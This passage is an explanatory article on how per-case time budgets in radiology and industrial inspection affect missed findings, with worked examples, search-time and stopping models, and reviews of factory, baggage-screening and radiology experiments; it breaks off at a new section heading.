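# Reading speed, missed findings and time budgets in radiology and visual inspection

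## What a time budget is and how missed findings are counted

In radiology and other visual inspection, a time budget is the time that staffing and targets allow a person to spend on each case. Radiologists, cytology screeners who look for abnormal cells on slides, airport baggage screeners and factory inspectors all search for faults that are usually absent, and all miss some that are present. Radiologists use the word "reader" for the person who examines an image and decides what it shows, and the term can also be used for people in the other jobs.

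AI triage has made time budgets a pressing matter. An AI system scores each case, and the department uses the score to decide which cases people read sooner, which get less human reading and which get none. The labour saved depends on which of these the department chooses. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) uses "triage" only for reordering the worklist and assumes that it saves about 1% of interpretation time, since people still read every case. Langlotz uses "delegation" for letting the AI dispose of a case with no human reading, and assumes that it saves 50% for mammograms and 40% for plain X-rays.

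Suppose ten readers share 600 X-rays a day, 60 each. An AI system clears 240 as probably normal, and the department then rosters five readers instead of ten. Each is now responsible for 120 cases and reads 72 of them. Someone must decide how many minutes to allow for each case read. The old time per case is a poor guide because it was set when the worklist included many more easy, normal cases.

### The budget as a division

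Few departments write a time budget down. Every department has one anyway, because it follows from two numbers:

time budget = net reading minutes in the shift ÷ cases read in the shift

Net reading minutes are the working time left after phone calls, meetings, teaching and breaks. Langlotz averaged two observational studies and put "perform and interpret the study" at 66.7% of a radiologist's time. That average rests on little data, since one study followed 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals and the other followed a single trainee specialist in neuroradiology. The category also includes hands-on procedures. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, a 2024 survey paper, cites an estimate that leaves less time for reading, with other tasks and switching between tasks taking up to half of working time.

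If readers spend two thirds of an eight-hour shift reading, each has 320 minutes for it. The ten readers in the example had 5.3 minutes per X-ray. The five who remain have 4.4 minutes per X-ray, and a larger share of their X-rays are abnormal.

The same division works on real workloads. Radiology Business, in *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, reported on a study of more than 46 million US examinations. The average radiologist read 49.1 a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, which on the assumptions above is about six and a half minutes each. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 to 73.9. If their days stayed at eight hours, their time budget fell from 5.7 minutes to 4.3, whether or not anybody decided that it should. (Some of them may simply have worked longer days.)

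An average over all examinations hides large differences in reading time, since a wrist X-ray and an abdominal CT scan each count as one case. *Time Is Money* (Sexauer and Bestler, 2022) used timestamps from a Swiss hospital's records to estimate dictation time for 106,127 examinations, nearly all of them CT scans, and found a mean of 16.6 minutes. At that pace, a reader would finish 19 in a 320-minute day. However, times estimated from timestamps include interruptions. In *Evaluating RVUs as a measure of workload for use in assessing fatigue*, Krupinski, MacKinnon and colleagues (2015) watched three radiologists read 100 cases. Interruptions took up 9.24% of the time, and all of them occurred in the middle of a case.

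### More images, and more cases per reader

The best-known figure for the growth of radiologists' work is now dated. In *The effects of changes in utilization*, McDonald and colleagues (2015) counted every CT and MRI examination at the Mayo Clinic from 1999 to 2010. The yearly number of examinations rose from 84,409 to 147,336, while the number of images grew tenfold. After adjustment for staffing, each radiologist had to interpret 2.9 images per minute of the working day in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010.

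Later counts show the same pattern. Troupis, Knight and Lau (2024) found in *What is the appropriate measure of radiology workload* that monthly studies per radiologist at a Melbourne hospital network did not rise between 2009 and 2022, but monthly images per radiologist rose from 48,781 to 243,518. Over 21 eight-hour days, the 2022 figure is about 24 images a minute. Lu, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden workload in pediatric radiology* that the average children's CT study grew from 43 to 266 images between 2004 and 2023, and the average MRI study from 186 to 1,292.

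These figures overstate the time pressure on readers if each image is counted as a unit of work. Scanners now cut the same organ into thinner slices, and a reader scrolls through them much like a film, so five times as many slices need not mean five times as much reading. But counting only studies must understate the pressure, since it would show no change at all in Melbourne.

Demand is also growing faster than staffing. The *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, reported that demand for complex imaging rose 9% in 2024–25, while the workforce grew 4.3%. Three quarters of departments now use AI. Over half use it to support image interpretation, and nearly three quarters of those report no effect on their workload.

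When staffing lags behind workload, cases can wait longer instead of being read faster. AuntMinnie, in *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, reported that turnaround times in US Medicare claims rose 177% between 2014 and 2024. Emergency cases can't wait as long. At one European hospital, according to *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* (2025), on-call neuroradiology work grew 130% in 15 years while the number of staff on each shift stayed the same. Unless staff on the earlier shifts had a lot of spare time, the minutes per case must have fallen.

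### Why relative value units are not minutes

American departments usually measure a radiologist's output in relative value units, or RVUs, the points that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses to set its fees. Each type of examination carries a fixed number of points, and the part for the doctor's work combines estimates of time and intensity. Because the points also reflect intensity, a manager setting a time budget can't read them directly as minutes.

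Krupinski and colleagues compared points with actual time in their 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.215, so the points accounted for less than 5% of the variation in time. Cases took longer when a trainee was present or when the reader opened earlier scans for comparison. The study included only three radiologists, but a much larger one reached a similar conclusion. *Radiology should consider ditching RVUs for a time-based productivity metric, study suggests*, an article in Radiology Business, described an analysis of 241,627 examinations from one hospital. The analysis's author, Sebro, concluded that RVUs tend to understate the time radiologists spend.

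The estimates behind the points come from surveys of doctors, and Medicare is concerned about low response rates and possible bias in the answers, according to the American College of Radiology's *2026 MPFS FR Detailed Summary Final*. Medicare can also change the number of points for a service by rule. For 2026, it cut the work RVUs of services that doctors do not bill by time by 2.5% because it expected efficiency gains, according to the Society of Interventional Radiology's *Medicare physician fee schedule final rule for 2026 conversion factor*. A radiologist whose yearly RVU target stays the same must now read about 2.6% more of the same cases to reach it, although the rule did not make any scan quicker to read.

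### Search, then decision

Whether a shorter time budget worsens performance depends on how readers use the time. Research on factory inspection splits the task into two steps. The inspector first searches for possible faults, then decides whether each one is a fault. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model built from these two steps predicted both detections and false alarms well, with correlations above 0.8 in all but one case across 11 data sets. Search is the step less likely to reach a high level of success.

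*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes a finer division of missed findings, which Harold Kundel and colleagues based on recordings of radiologists' eye movements. In a search error, the reader's gaze never lands on the abnormality. In a recognition error, it lands there for less than about half a second, too briefly for the reader to register anything wrong. In a decision error, the reader looks at the abnormality for longer but does not see it as abnormal, or dismisses it.

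A perceptual error is a miss in which the reader did not notice the finding, rather than noticing it and misjudging it. Taylor reports that perceptual errors make up 48–80% of all diagnostic errors in the radiology literature. The range is probably this wide because a report that omits a nodule looks the same whether the reader overlooked it or saw it and thought it harmless.

Extra time should help most when the reader has not yet looked at the abnormality. It helps less with other errors, and it can introduce new ones. Inspectors with too little time miss defects, but those with too much begin to report defects that are not there. Some misses have little to do with time. In one experiment that Taylor describes, 24 chest radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than 80% failed to notice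 it, and most of those had looked straight at it. Readers also tend to stop searching early once they have found something. In a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities, readers detected the first about 78% of the time and the second and third only about 40%. Enough time for a second look might recover some of those later findings, but only if the reader uses it to keep searching.

### Counting misses in 1,000 cases

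Suppose 10 of 1,000 screening cases contain the abnormality being sought. This share, called the prevalence, is 1%. The numbers in this table are invented but plausible.

| | Abnormality present | Abnormality absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports it | 8 | 50 (false alarms) | 58 |
| Reader does not report it | 2 (misses) | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

If ten of 1,000 cases contain an abnormality and a reader finds eight of them, the detection rate is 80%. The two misses can be counted as 20% of the abnormalities or as two per thousand cases read. Someone who reported no abnormalities would be right in 99% of cases, so overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a search for rare things.

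Prevalence affects the number of misses per thousand cases read, but not the percentage of abnormal cases missed. If AI triage removes normal cases until the prevalence among the remaining cases is 5%, a reader who still misses 20% of abnormal cases will make ten misses per thousand cases read. A rise in misses per thousand after triage therefore does not necessarily mean that the reader has become worse.

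### How errors come to light

The table requires knowing the truth about all 1,000 cases, which a working department does not. It learns of errors one at a time, when a second radiologist reads the same scan and disagrees, when the first reader reconsiders and adds a correction (an addendum) to the signed report, or when the patient comes back a year later with a tumour that, in hindsight, was visible on the old scan.

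Many American departments collect disagreements through RADPEER, a peer-review programme run by the American College of Radiology. A radiologist who opens an earlier scan for comparison also scores the earlier report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable discrepancy, and 3 means a discrepancy on a finding that a radiologist should get right most of the time. An added letter marks whether the discrepancy was likely to matter to the patient. Discrepancies are only a proxy for errors, because the second radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

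Serious discrepancies in routine review commonly come to a few per thousand cases. Studies that start from known abnormalities give miss rates of 20–30%. The bone X-ray study, with 22% of first findings missed, is one example, and See and colleagues give 20–30% as the typical error rate in industrial inspection, with misses much more common than false alarms. (Their source for that range dates from 1975. The same paper puts the error rate for very simple accept-or-reject tasks as low as one in 1,000, and cites detection of only around 50% in dye tests for surface cracks.)

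Both sets of numbers can be true, mostly because, as the table shows, the first counts errors against all cases and the second counts them against abnormal cases only. If an equally good second reader independently read all 1,000 cases, they would catch 80% of the two misses, and the department would record 1.6 missed findings per thousand cases for a reader who misses one abnormality in five. The actual number would be lower, because a finding that is hard for one reader is usually hard for the next.

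Prevalence doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If 300 of every 1,000 cases on a hospital worklist were abnormal, a 20% miss rate would mean 60 misses per thousand. Part of the remaining gap comes from difficulty, because experimenters often choose subtle abnormalities, whereas routine work includes plenty of obvious fractures. The rest comes from what reviewers look for and record. They may let small differences pass, or hesitate to mark down a colleague. Reviewers find more discrepancies when they search determinedly. Taylor's department, at a children's hospital in Boston, compared reports with later review of the images and with patients' outcomes, and identified 11,346 discrepancies in more than 477,000 cases, which is 2.4%, or 24 per thousand.

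The low routine figure can mislead anyone setting a time budget because it can hide a rise in missed findings. Suppose faster reading raises the miss rate in the table from 20% to 30%. A department that re-reads 500 cases a month, with a second reader who catches 80% of the first reader's misses, would expect to find 0.8 misses a month before the change and 1.2 after it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. To detect the rise, the department has to know how many abnormalities the cases contained, for instance by placing cases with known answers in the ordinary worklist.

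## Estimating how detection depends on search time

A department that plans to cut reading time can use the search-time curve to estimate how many more abnormalities its readers will miss. The curve relates the time a person spends searching to the chance of finding a target that is present. Engineers who studied factory inspection derived its usual form from the way people move their eyes.

### A search as a series of glances

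The eye searches an image in jumps, stopping about three times a second to take in a small area. An inspector can detect a fault only if it falls within an area around the line of sight called the visual lobe. Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, note that inspectors' eye movements look random on some objects, such as circuit boards, and partly orderly on others, such as aircraft structures. In both cases, a model in which every glance lands at random predicts quite well how often people find a fault in a given time.

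Suppose the visual lobe covers one hundredth of the image, and a person who looks at the right place has a 50% chance of noticing the target. Each glance then has a 1 in 200 chance of success. The chance that the target is still unfound after n glances is (199/200)^n, which is very close to e^(−n/200). At three glances a second, 200 glances take 67 seconds. If τ (tau) stands for that time, the chance of having found the target by time t is

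P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the mean time a person takes to find the target. In general,

τ = (time per glance × area to search) ÷ (area of visual lobe × chance of noticing the target when looking at it)

A search of length τ finds 63% of targets, one of 2τ finds 86%, and one of 3τ finds 95%, so each extra minute finds fewer targets than the one before. According to the formula, a larger visual lobe or a smaller search area would also improve detection. Better lighting and contrast enlarge the lobe, and instructions about which parts to skip reduce the area. Drury and Watson see little to gain from quicker glances, because people cannot easily learn to make them.

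### What a cut in time does to misses

Few departments know τ, but they don't need it to estimate the effect of cutting search time. If readers miss a share m of targets now, multiplying their search time by f changes that share to m^f. This follows from the curve, since e^(−ft/τ) is e^(−t/τ) raised to the power f.

A reader who misses 10% of targets would therefore miss about 32% in half the time (0.1^0.5), and about 15% if the time fell by 19% (0.1^0.81). In the earlier example of ten readers reduced to five, the time per X-ray fell 17%, from 5.3 minutes to 4.4. If those readers used to miss 20% of abnormalities, the rule predicts they would now miss 26%.

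The rule applies to search time, which is only part of reading time. Suppose a case takes five minutes, including one minute of dictation that the reader can't shorten. Cutting the total by 19% then cuts search time by 24%, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 17%.

### Orderly searchers and unequal targets

The random model assumes that people often look at the same place twice. A perfectly systematic searcher never does, so their chance of finding the target rises in a straight line with search time until they have covered the whole image. Systematic search is always more efficient than random search. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats systematic search as the upper bound on what real inspectors achieve and random search as the lower bound.

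Systematic search is efficient, but hurrying it can still cause many misses. A systematic searcher who has time to cover only 90% of the image misses 10% of targets. In half that time, the searcher covers 45% and misses 55%, far more than the 32% that the m^f rule predicts. A systematic searcher with time to spare would miss no more targets until the cut in time used up the spare time.

Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose half the targets are so obvious that readers always find them, and readers miss 20% of the rest, so the overall miss rate is 10%. Halving the search time raises the miss rate to 45% for the harder targets and 22% overall.

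Readers will miss some targets however long they search, either because the image barely shows them or because the reader looks at them and judges them harmless. If readers miss 20% of abnormalities and half of those misses are of this kind, halving the time raises the total to 40%, where the simple rule, m^f, predicts 45%. The rule's relative error is much larger when a department doubles the time, which would leave 11% of abnormalities missed where the rule predicts only 4%. The rule therefore probably overstates the benefit of longer reading times.

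### Evidence from factories and baggage screening

The engineer Colin Drury reported seven industrial studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973). The relation between speed and accuracy was similar across products, although his theoretical models only partly accounted for it. He proposed using the relation to calculate the most economical inspection speed, and from that the number of inspectors a factory needs.

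Drury's 1975 model of sheet-material inspection combines search and decision. Suppose an inspector recognizes 90% of the faults they find but also mistakes 10% of the harmless marks they find for faults. If they have time to find 60% of the faults and 60% of the harmless marks, they report 54% of the faults and 6% of the harmless marks. If they have time to find 90% of each, they report 81% and 9%. Extra time can therefore add false alarms even if the inspector's standards stay the same.

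The model later fitted other kinds of inspection, including the 11 data sets that See and colleagues summarised. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger applied it to airport security. They had 416 baggage screeners each judge 40 X-ray images, half of which contained a bomb, and fitted the curve separately to each screener's response times. On average, the curve accounted for 82% of the variation in the hits data and 80% in the false-alarm data.

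That is a good fit, but many smooth rising curves would fit fairly well, because the data for each curve were cumulative and could only rise. The experiment recorded when screeners chose to answer and did not hurry them, so it cannot directly show how many bombs they would have missed with less time.

Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, tested whether that difference matters. Twelve practised people did a computer search task both by searching until they had finished and by searching for a fixed time. The two methods differed significantly in only one of 15 comparisons. For a simple search, the times at which people find targets therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to what they would find under a time limit, but a radiologist's search is more complex.

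The m^f rule should be applied only to the part of the miss rate that comes from failed searches. Drury and Watson describe an analysis of videos of 11 aircraft inspectors looking for cracks around rivets. When an inspector stopped to change the angle of the flashlight, move their head or feel the surface, the analysts assumed the inspector had found something and was deciding whether it was a crack. The inspectors found only about 60% of the cracks in their searches, and these search failures accounted for most of their misses. In such a task, the rule should apply to most of the miss rate.

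### Chest X-rays seen for a quarter of a second

Radiologists can find some abnormalities before they have had time to search. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers the chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers saw the X-rays for 0.25 seconds, 1 second, 4 seconds or as long as they liked. They noticed obvious cancers almost every time, even at 0.25 seconds. They were more likely to miss cancers at 1 second or less than at 4 seconds or more, and did about as well with 4 seconds as with unlimited time. Even with unlimited time, they missed some subtle cancers.

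A quarter of a second is roughly one glance, so a model of successive random glances cannot explain those first detections. *Chest "gestalt" and detectability of lung lesions* describes a fast overall impression, based on what the reader has learned a chest should look like, followed by a slower scan. The experimenters turned X-rays on their side or upside down to disturb the overall impression without removing any information, and three readers found both obvious and subtle cancers harder to detect. For an experienced reader, the search-time curve therefore starts well above zero and rises with time.

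The experiment does not show that four seconds is enough for a chest X-ray, because the observers were looking for one disease and two thirds of the patients had it. A radiologist at work must also check the heart, the bones, any tubes and lines and the edges of the image, then compare earlier scans and write a report. The more useful finding is that time matters most for subtle cancers. A department that cut its reading times and checked only that its readers still caught the obvious cancers could wrongly conclude that detection had not changed.

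### Hurrying the same inspectors

In the most informative factory experiment, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973, *Studies of Visual Inspection*) asked nine experienced inspectors at IBM to examine microchips for several kinds of flaw at five speeds. Each inspector saw 792 chips at each speed, 18% of them flawed, and a pointer showed whether she was keeping up. Their normal speed was a few seconds per chip. The table compares the misses with what the m^f rule predicts from the normal speed. The last column covers two kinds of flaw that were hard to find but easy to judge once found.

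| Time per chip (normal = 1) | Misses predicted by m^f | Misses, all flaws | Misses, hard-to-find flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 29.6% | 86.4% |
| 1 | (starting point) | 23.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 16.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 18.0% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 16.4% | 42.6% |

Hurrying the inspectors increased their misses, but by much less than the rule predicts. Allowing 1.5 times the normal time removed more than a quarter of the misses, and doubling or tripling the time removed no more. Inspectors also found the slow speeds tedious. False alarms rose slightly, from 1.8% of good chips at double speed to an average of 2.6% at the three slower speeds, but that difference could be due to chance.

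The miss rate at which the curve flattens partly reflects judgment calls about borderline chips. The researchers had classed 27 of the 990 chips as borderline before the experiment. Excluding them lowers the miss rate at the slower speeds from 16–18% to 10–12%.

Most of the remaining discrepancy probably arises because some flaws were harder to see than others. When inspectors saw the same chips again on another day, they judged 97% of them the same way. If every flawed chip had been equally hard and every error random, they would have agreed with themselves on only about 90%, so they evidently missed many of the same chips twice. Some flaws were visible at all of these speeds and others at none, so search time affected detection only for the flaws in between.

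At double speed, misses among the hard-to-find flaws rose from 56% to 86%, more than the 75% that the rule predicts. The search time may have fallen by more than half, because handling each chip and pressing a button took as long as before. If those tasks used a third of the normal time, halving the total would leave only a quarter of the search time, and the rule would then predict almost exactly 86%. Inspectors may also have given up on the hardest flaws when hurried. Misses across all flaws rose only from 23% to 30%, which understates the effect of hurrying on the flaws that most needed a search.

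The inspectors could spend longer on one chip and catch up on the next, as can a reader with a time budget. A machine that shows every item for a fixed time removes that freedom. Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, had students look for flaws in simple patterns. Six students who saw each pattern for a fixed time were right 85% of the time at half a second and 90% at one second. Six others, who set their own pace, took 1.1 seconds on average and were right 94% of the time. With groups this small, the gap between 90% and 94% may be due to chance. But Schlegel and Beneke also cite an experiment in which both members of a pair inspected at the same rate, and the one who controlled the rate did better. Experiments with a fixed time per item may therefore exaggerate the harm from a budget that averages the same time per item.

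### Why fast inspectors can be accurate

Another of Schoonard and colleagues' experiments seems to point the opposite way. They recorded the eye movements of inspectors who judged slides of chips at their own pace, and got usable data from five. The two fastest took about 2.6 seconds per slide and misjudged 10% and 12% of the slides. The two least accurate took 4.0 seconds on average and misjudged 15% and 16%. Experience does not explain the result, since the most accurate inspector had the least.

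Similarly, the baggage screeners who had completed a computer training course took an average of 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb correctly, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others, and were also better at telling bombs from harmless items. Thackray's study of simulated aircraft inspection found no relationship between speed and accuracy, according to Flight Safety Foundation (1996).

Five inspectors are too few to settle much, but the pattern is plausible, and it doesn't rule out harm from hurrying. The fast chip inspectors made fewer glances, not shorter ones, with about nine per slide compared with about 15 for the least accurate pair. Perhaps they took in more at each glance or knew better where to look, either of which would give them a smaller τ in the model.

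Suppose Anna needs one minute on average to find a target and Ben needs two. Anna searches for 2.5 minutes and misses 8% of targets, while Ben searches for four minutes and misses 14%. Halving their search times would raise Anna's miss rate to 29% and Ben's to 37%. A manager who plotted only their original times and miss rates might conclude that speed does no harm, because Anna is both faster and more accurate.

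Comparing different people mixes the effect of time with the effect of skill. Only a comparison of the same person at different speeds, on equally difficult cases, shows what a tighter time budget does. An experiment that makes radiologists read CT scans at double their usual speed is therefore better evidence about time budgets than a comparison of fast radiologists with slow ones. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* similarly distinguishes changes that can improve both speed and accuracy, such as better training or lighting, from pushing a person to work faster at an unchanged task, which trades accuracy for speed.

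### When to stop looking

No time budget can bring misses to zero, so someone has to decide when a further minute is no longer worth its cost. Suppose that finding a target is worth V, a minute of search costs c, and the target is present with probability p. The expected value of searching for t minutes is

pV(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct

The next minute adds value at a rate of (pV/τ)e^(−t/τ), which falls as the search goes on. The reader should stop when that rate has fallen to c, which happens at

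t* = τ ln(pV/cτ)

Suppose a target is present in 1% of cases, readers need two minutes on average to find it, and finding one is worth 2,000 minutes of reading. Then pV/cτ is 10, and the best stopping time is 2 × ln 10, or 4.6 minutes. Readers who stop then will miss 10% of targets. If only 0.5% of cases contain the target, the best stopping time falls to 3.2 minutes and the miss rate rises to 20%.

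Both examples give one miss per thousand cases, since ten targets with 10% missed and five targets with 20% missed each come to one. The formula gives the same result at any prevalence above one in 1,000. If AI triage removed enough normal cases to raise the prevalence from 1% to 5%, with the remaining targets no easier or harder to find, the best search time would rise to 7.8 minutes and the miss rate would fall to 2%. Below a prevalence of one in 1,000, the best search time is zero, because the expected findings from even the first minute are too few to justify the time.

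V is the hardest number to agree on, but the best time is not very sensitive to it. Doubling V in this example adds only 1.4 minutes. Errors in τ can matter as much. If readers need three minutes on average to find the target, the best time rises from 4.6 minutes to 5.7.

The formula ignores false alarms, assumes a single kind of target with a known prevalence, and counts the full search time even when the reader finds the target early. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) extends the method to several kinds of fault and to work at a pace that someone else sets. The answer changes if search is perfectly systematic, because every minute is then equally productive until the reader has covered the whole image. The best policy in that case is to search either all of the image or none of it.

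Drury and Watson derive a stopping rule in the same way, but they use the calculation to show the pressures on inspectors, not to suggest weighing an air disaster against an inspector's wages. People tend to search longer when a fault is more likely or matters more, and to stop sooner when their time is worth more, much as the model implies. A manager who makes time scarcer can therefore expect readers to stop earlier, even if nobody tells them to.

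## What happens when radiologists read faster

In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at a New Jersey hospital hurried radiologists much as the IBM researchers had hurried chip inspectors. Keen (2015) described the set-up in *The tradeoff dilemma*. A specialist with more than 25 years of experience chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. The simplest used no contrast dye, showed nothing complicated and had no earlier scans to compare. The harder ones showed, for example, abscesses, spreading cancer or the after-effects of surgery.

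Five radiologists each read 12 scans at normal speed, which averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds per scan, and another 12 of similar difficulty in half their normal time. They used their ordinary workstations and dictation software. An experienced radiologist then checked their reports and classified the mistakes as major or minor.

The five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of them made more major misses at double speed, and the fifth made fewer.

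Five of the 16 misses at double speed were in the simplest scans. The researchers concluded that haste makes readers miss obvious abnormalities as well as subtle ones. That does not quite follow, because a simple scan can contain a subtle finding. However, the chest X-ray experiment by Oestmann and colleagues supports the idea. With false alarms held at 20%, their observers detected 98% of obvious cancers in unlimited time and 70% in a quarter of a second. For subtle cancers, the figures were 74% and 30%.

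### What 120 readings can show

Sokolovskaya and colleagues calculated a P value of .032, which means that if speed made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A standard calculation of this kind treats the 120 readings as unrelated, but they came from five radiologists, two of whom made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. Counting each radiologist as a single observation is safer, but it leaves only five observations. Even if speed made no difference, at least four of the five would do worse at the faster speed about one time in five.

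The size of the effect is even less certain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the readings were independent, runs from about 1.1 times as many major misses to about six times as many. The m^f rule predicts 13 misses at double speed if half the scans contained an important abnormality and 19 if all of them did. The 16 observed are compatible with this rule, but also with many others.

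Another reason for caution is that the fast and slow sets contained different scans. The normal times were also self-reported, so double speed may not have been exactly double. Halving the time is also a much bigger change than most departments would make on purpose. In the earlier example, where ten readers were reduced to five, time per case fell by 17%, and this experiment didn't test any cut smaller than 50%.

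Even so, the result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because the researchers set the speed and compared each radiologist with themselves. Laboratory research also makes the direction of the effect more plausible. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior*, from 2026, reviews experiments in which people searched X-ray images, letters or shapes under time pressure, and reports that they consistently searched faster but less accurately. It would be surprising if radiologists were exempt, but how much accuracy they lose for a modest cut in time is unknown.

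### False alarms under pressure

Radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure in a 2003 experiment by Edwards and colleagues, which Whitaker and Cox summarise in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*. Edwards and colleagues asked 14 radiologists to report on 90 plain X-rays in three batches of 30, each at a different speed. Nearly all of them halved their original reporting time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

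Drury's model of search and decision predicts fewer false alarms when readers hurry, because a reader who searches less comes across fewer harmless marks to mistake for disease. A department that tracked only false alarms could therefore think that hurrying had improved its readers. Given the radiologists' remark about the pace, short experiments may also understate the harm, since a batch of 30 X-rays is over fairly quickly, whereas a time budget applies all day.

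Whitaker and Cox randomly divided 21 final-year student radiographers into three groups, which had 15 seconds, 30 seconds or unlimited time for each of 30 X-rays of bones and joints, half of them abnormal. The 15-second group correctly identified 86% of the normal images as normal, compared with 74% for the 30-second group and 73% for the unlimited group. Detection rates for the abnormal images were 80%, 83% and 76%, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each group had only seven students, and each student worked under only one time condition, so one weak student could noticeably change a group's average. The slowest student in the unlimited group was also the least accurate.

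Readers also speed up when nobody hurries them. In breast screening, some radiologists read mammograms in batches with few breaks between cases. According to EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* (2025), their time per case fell from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes within a batch. The false-alarm rate fell from 15.5% on the first case to 10.5% by the third, and the detection rate held steady. These readers had probably settled into the task, so the result doesn't show that they would do equally well if their department cut their time by the same 16%.

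The gain may not last through a long session. Taylor-Phillips and Elze, whose work AuntMinnieEurope reported, re-analysed data from six earlier studies. In the four that recorded times, readers spent 9–23% less time per case as the session went on. The three studies with the longest sessions also showed signs of a lower detection rate or fewer false alarms. Speed and tiredness change together over a session, so these data cannot show which was responsible.

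### Errors in ordinary work

Experiments put radiologists in an artificial situation. Hospital records avoid that problem but have another, because radiologists doing ordinary work decide how long to spend on each case.

Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, studied 254 errors that colleagues had flagged at a large academic hospital over 19 months. Of these, 190 were perceptual errors, in which the reader did not notice the finding, and 64 were interpretation errors, in which the reader noticed it but misinterpreted it. Among the 217 errors with shift records, readers averaged 6.01 cases an hour (about ten minutes per case) on shifts with perceptual errors and 5.03 (about twelve minutes per case) on shifts with interpretation errors (P = .004).

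Patel and colleagues compared errors only with other errors, not with correctly read cases, so their study doesn't establish that fast reading causes perceptual errors. They would have seen the same pattern if fast shifts had the usual number of perceptual errors and unusually few misinterpretations. The type of scan may also play a part. Errors on MRI scans had about twice the odds of being misinterpretations that errors on CT scans had. MRI scans also generally take longer to read, so a day with many of them would tend to be slower and to produce more misinterpretations, even if nobody felt rushed on other days.

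Perceptual errors also came later in the shift than misinterpretations, at about the 24th case on average compared with the 18th. Much of that difference arises because the shifts with perceptual errors contained more cases, 42.5 on average compared with 36.7. Perceptual errors came about 55% of the way through the list, and misinterpretations about 49%.

Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) compared 564 examinations that contained errors with 1,019 that did not, all read by 16 neuroradiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. The examinations with errors took longer to read, with a mean of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, whereas one might expect them to have taken less time if haste caused the errors. However, they also came from busier shifts. The link between longer reading and error was significant on weekdays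 but not at weekends, when there were fewer examinations to analyse.

A third result falls in between. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital, took two years of cases from the hospital's discrepancy meetings in which the report had not mentioned the abnormality. He paired each with a randomly chosen earlier scan by the same reader, of the same type and body part, done for the same reason and read at about the same time of day. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) reports that the 27 CT scans with missed findings took an average of 25.8 minutes to read and their controls 25.0. The 30 X-rays took 1.2 minutes and their controls 1.0. Neither difference was close to significant.

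Lazic's matching is a strength because it removes differences between fast and slow readers, but the sample was too small for the negative result to mean much. CT reading times varied so widely that the data are compatible with the missed cases having taken anywhere from eight minutes less than the controls to nearly ten minutes more.

### Why missed cases can take longer

The studies seem to conflict because difficult cases both take longer and produce more misses. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose radiologists read 400 abnormal scans, 200 easy and 200 hard. They read half of each kind at their normal pace and the rest in 25% less time, and their misses rise as the m^f rule predicts.

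| Type of scan and pace | Minutes per scan | Scans | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, normal pace | 8 | 100 | 4 |
| Easy, hurried | 6 | 100 | 9 |
| Hard, normal pace | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Hard, hurried | 15 | 100 | 30 |

Hurrying more than doubles misses on easy scans and increases misses on hard scans by half. Yet scans with misses took an average of 14.9 minutes, compared with 11.8 minutes for scans without misses. Someone looking only at these averages could wrongly conclude that reading faster reduces misses.

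Comparing hard scans only with other hard scans removes the paradox but leaves a very small difference to detect. Hard scans with misses took 17.0 minutes on average, and those without took 17.7. If times varied as much as they did among Lazic's CT scans, a researcher would need roughly 9,000 missed cases, and as many controls, to detect that difference reliably. Lazic had 27 missed cases, too few to reveal harm of this size even with perfect matching.

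Ivanovic and colleagues suggested that complexity and interruptions might explain the longer times they found. If so, their two main findings are compatible, because a busy shift may leave less time for the average case while the cases with errors are the ones that needed the most time.

Finding something suspicious can also lengthen reading time. Carney's team had radiologists read test sets of 109 mammograms, which produced 11,484 interpretations. Among the cancer cases, each additional minute of viewing was associated with a 1.12-fold higher probability that the reader would identify the cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Among very confident readers, longer viewing was also associated with more false alarms. But the radiologists spent longer on images that had significant findings or that left them unsure, according to AuntMinnie. A reader who sees a suspicious shadow will naturally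 keep examining it, so the extra minute may have come after the detection without contributing to it.

### Timing only the normal scans

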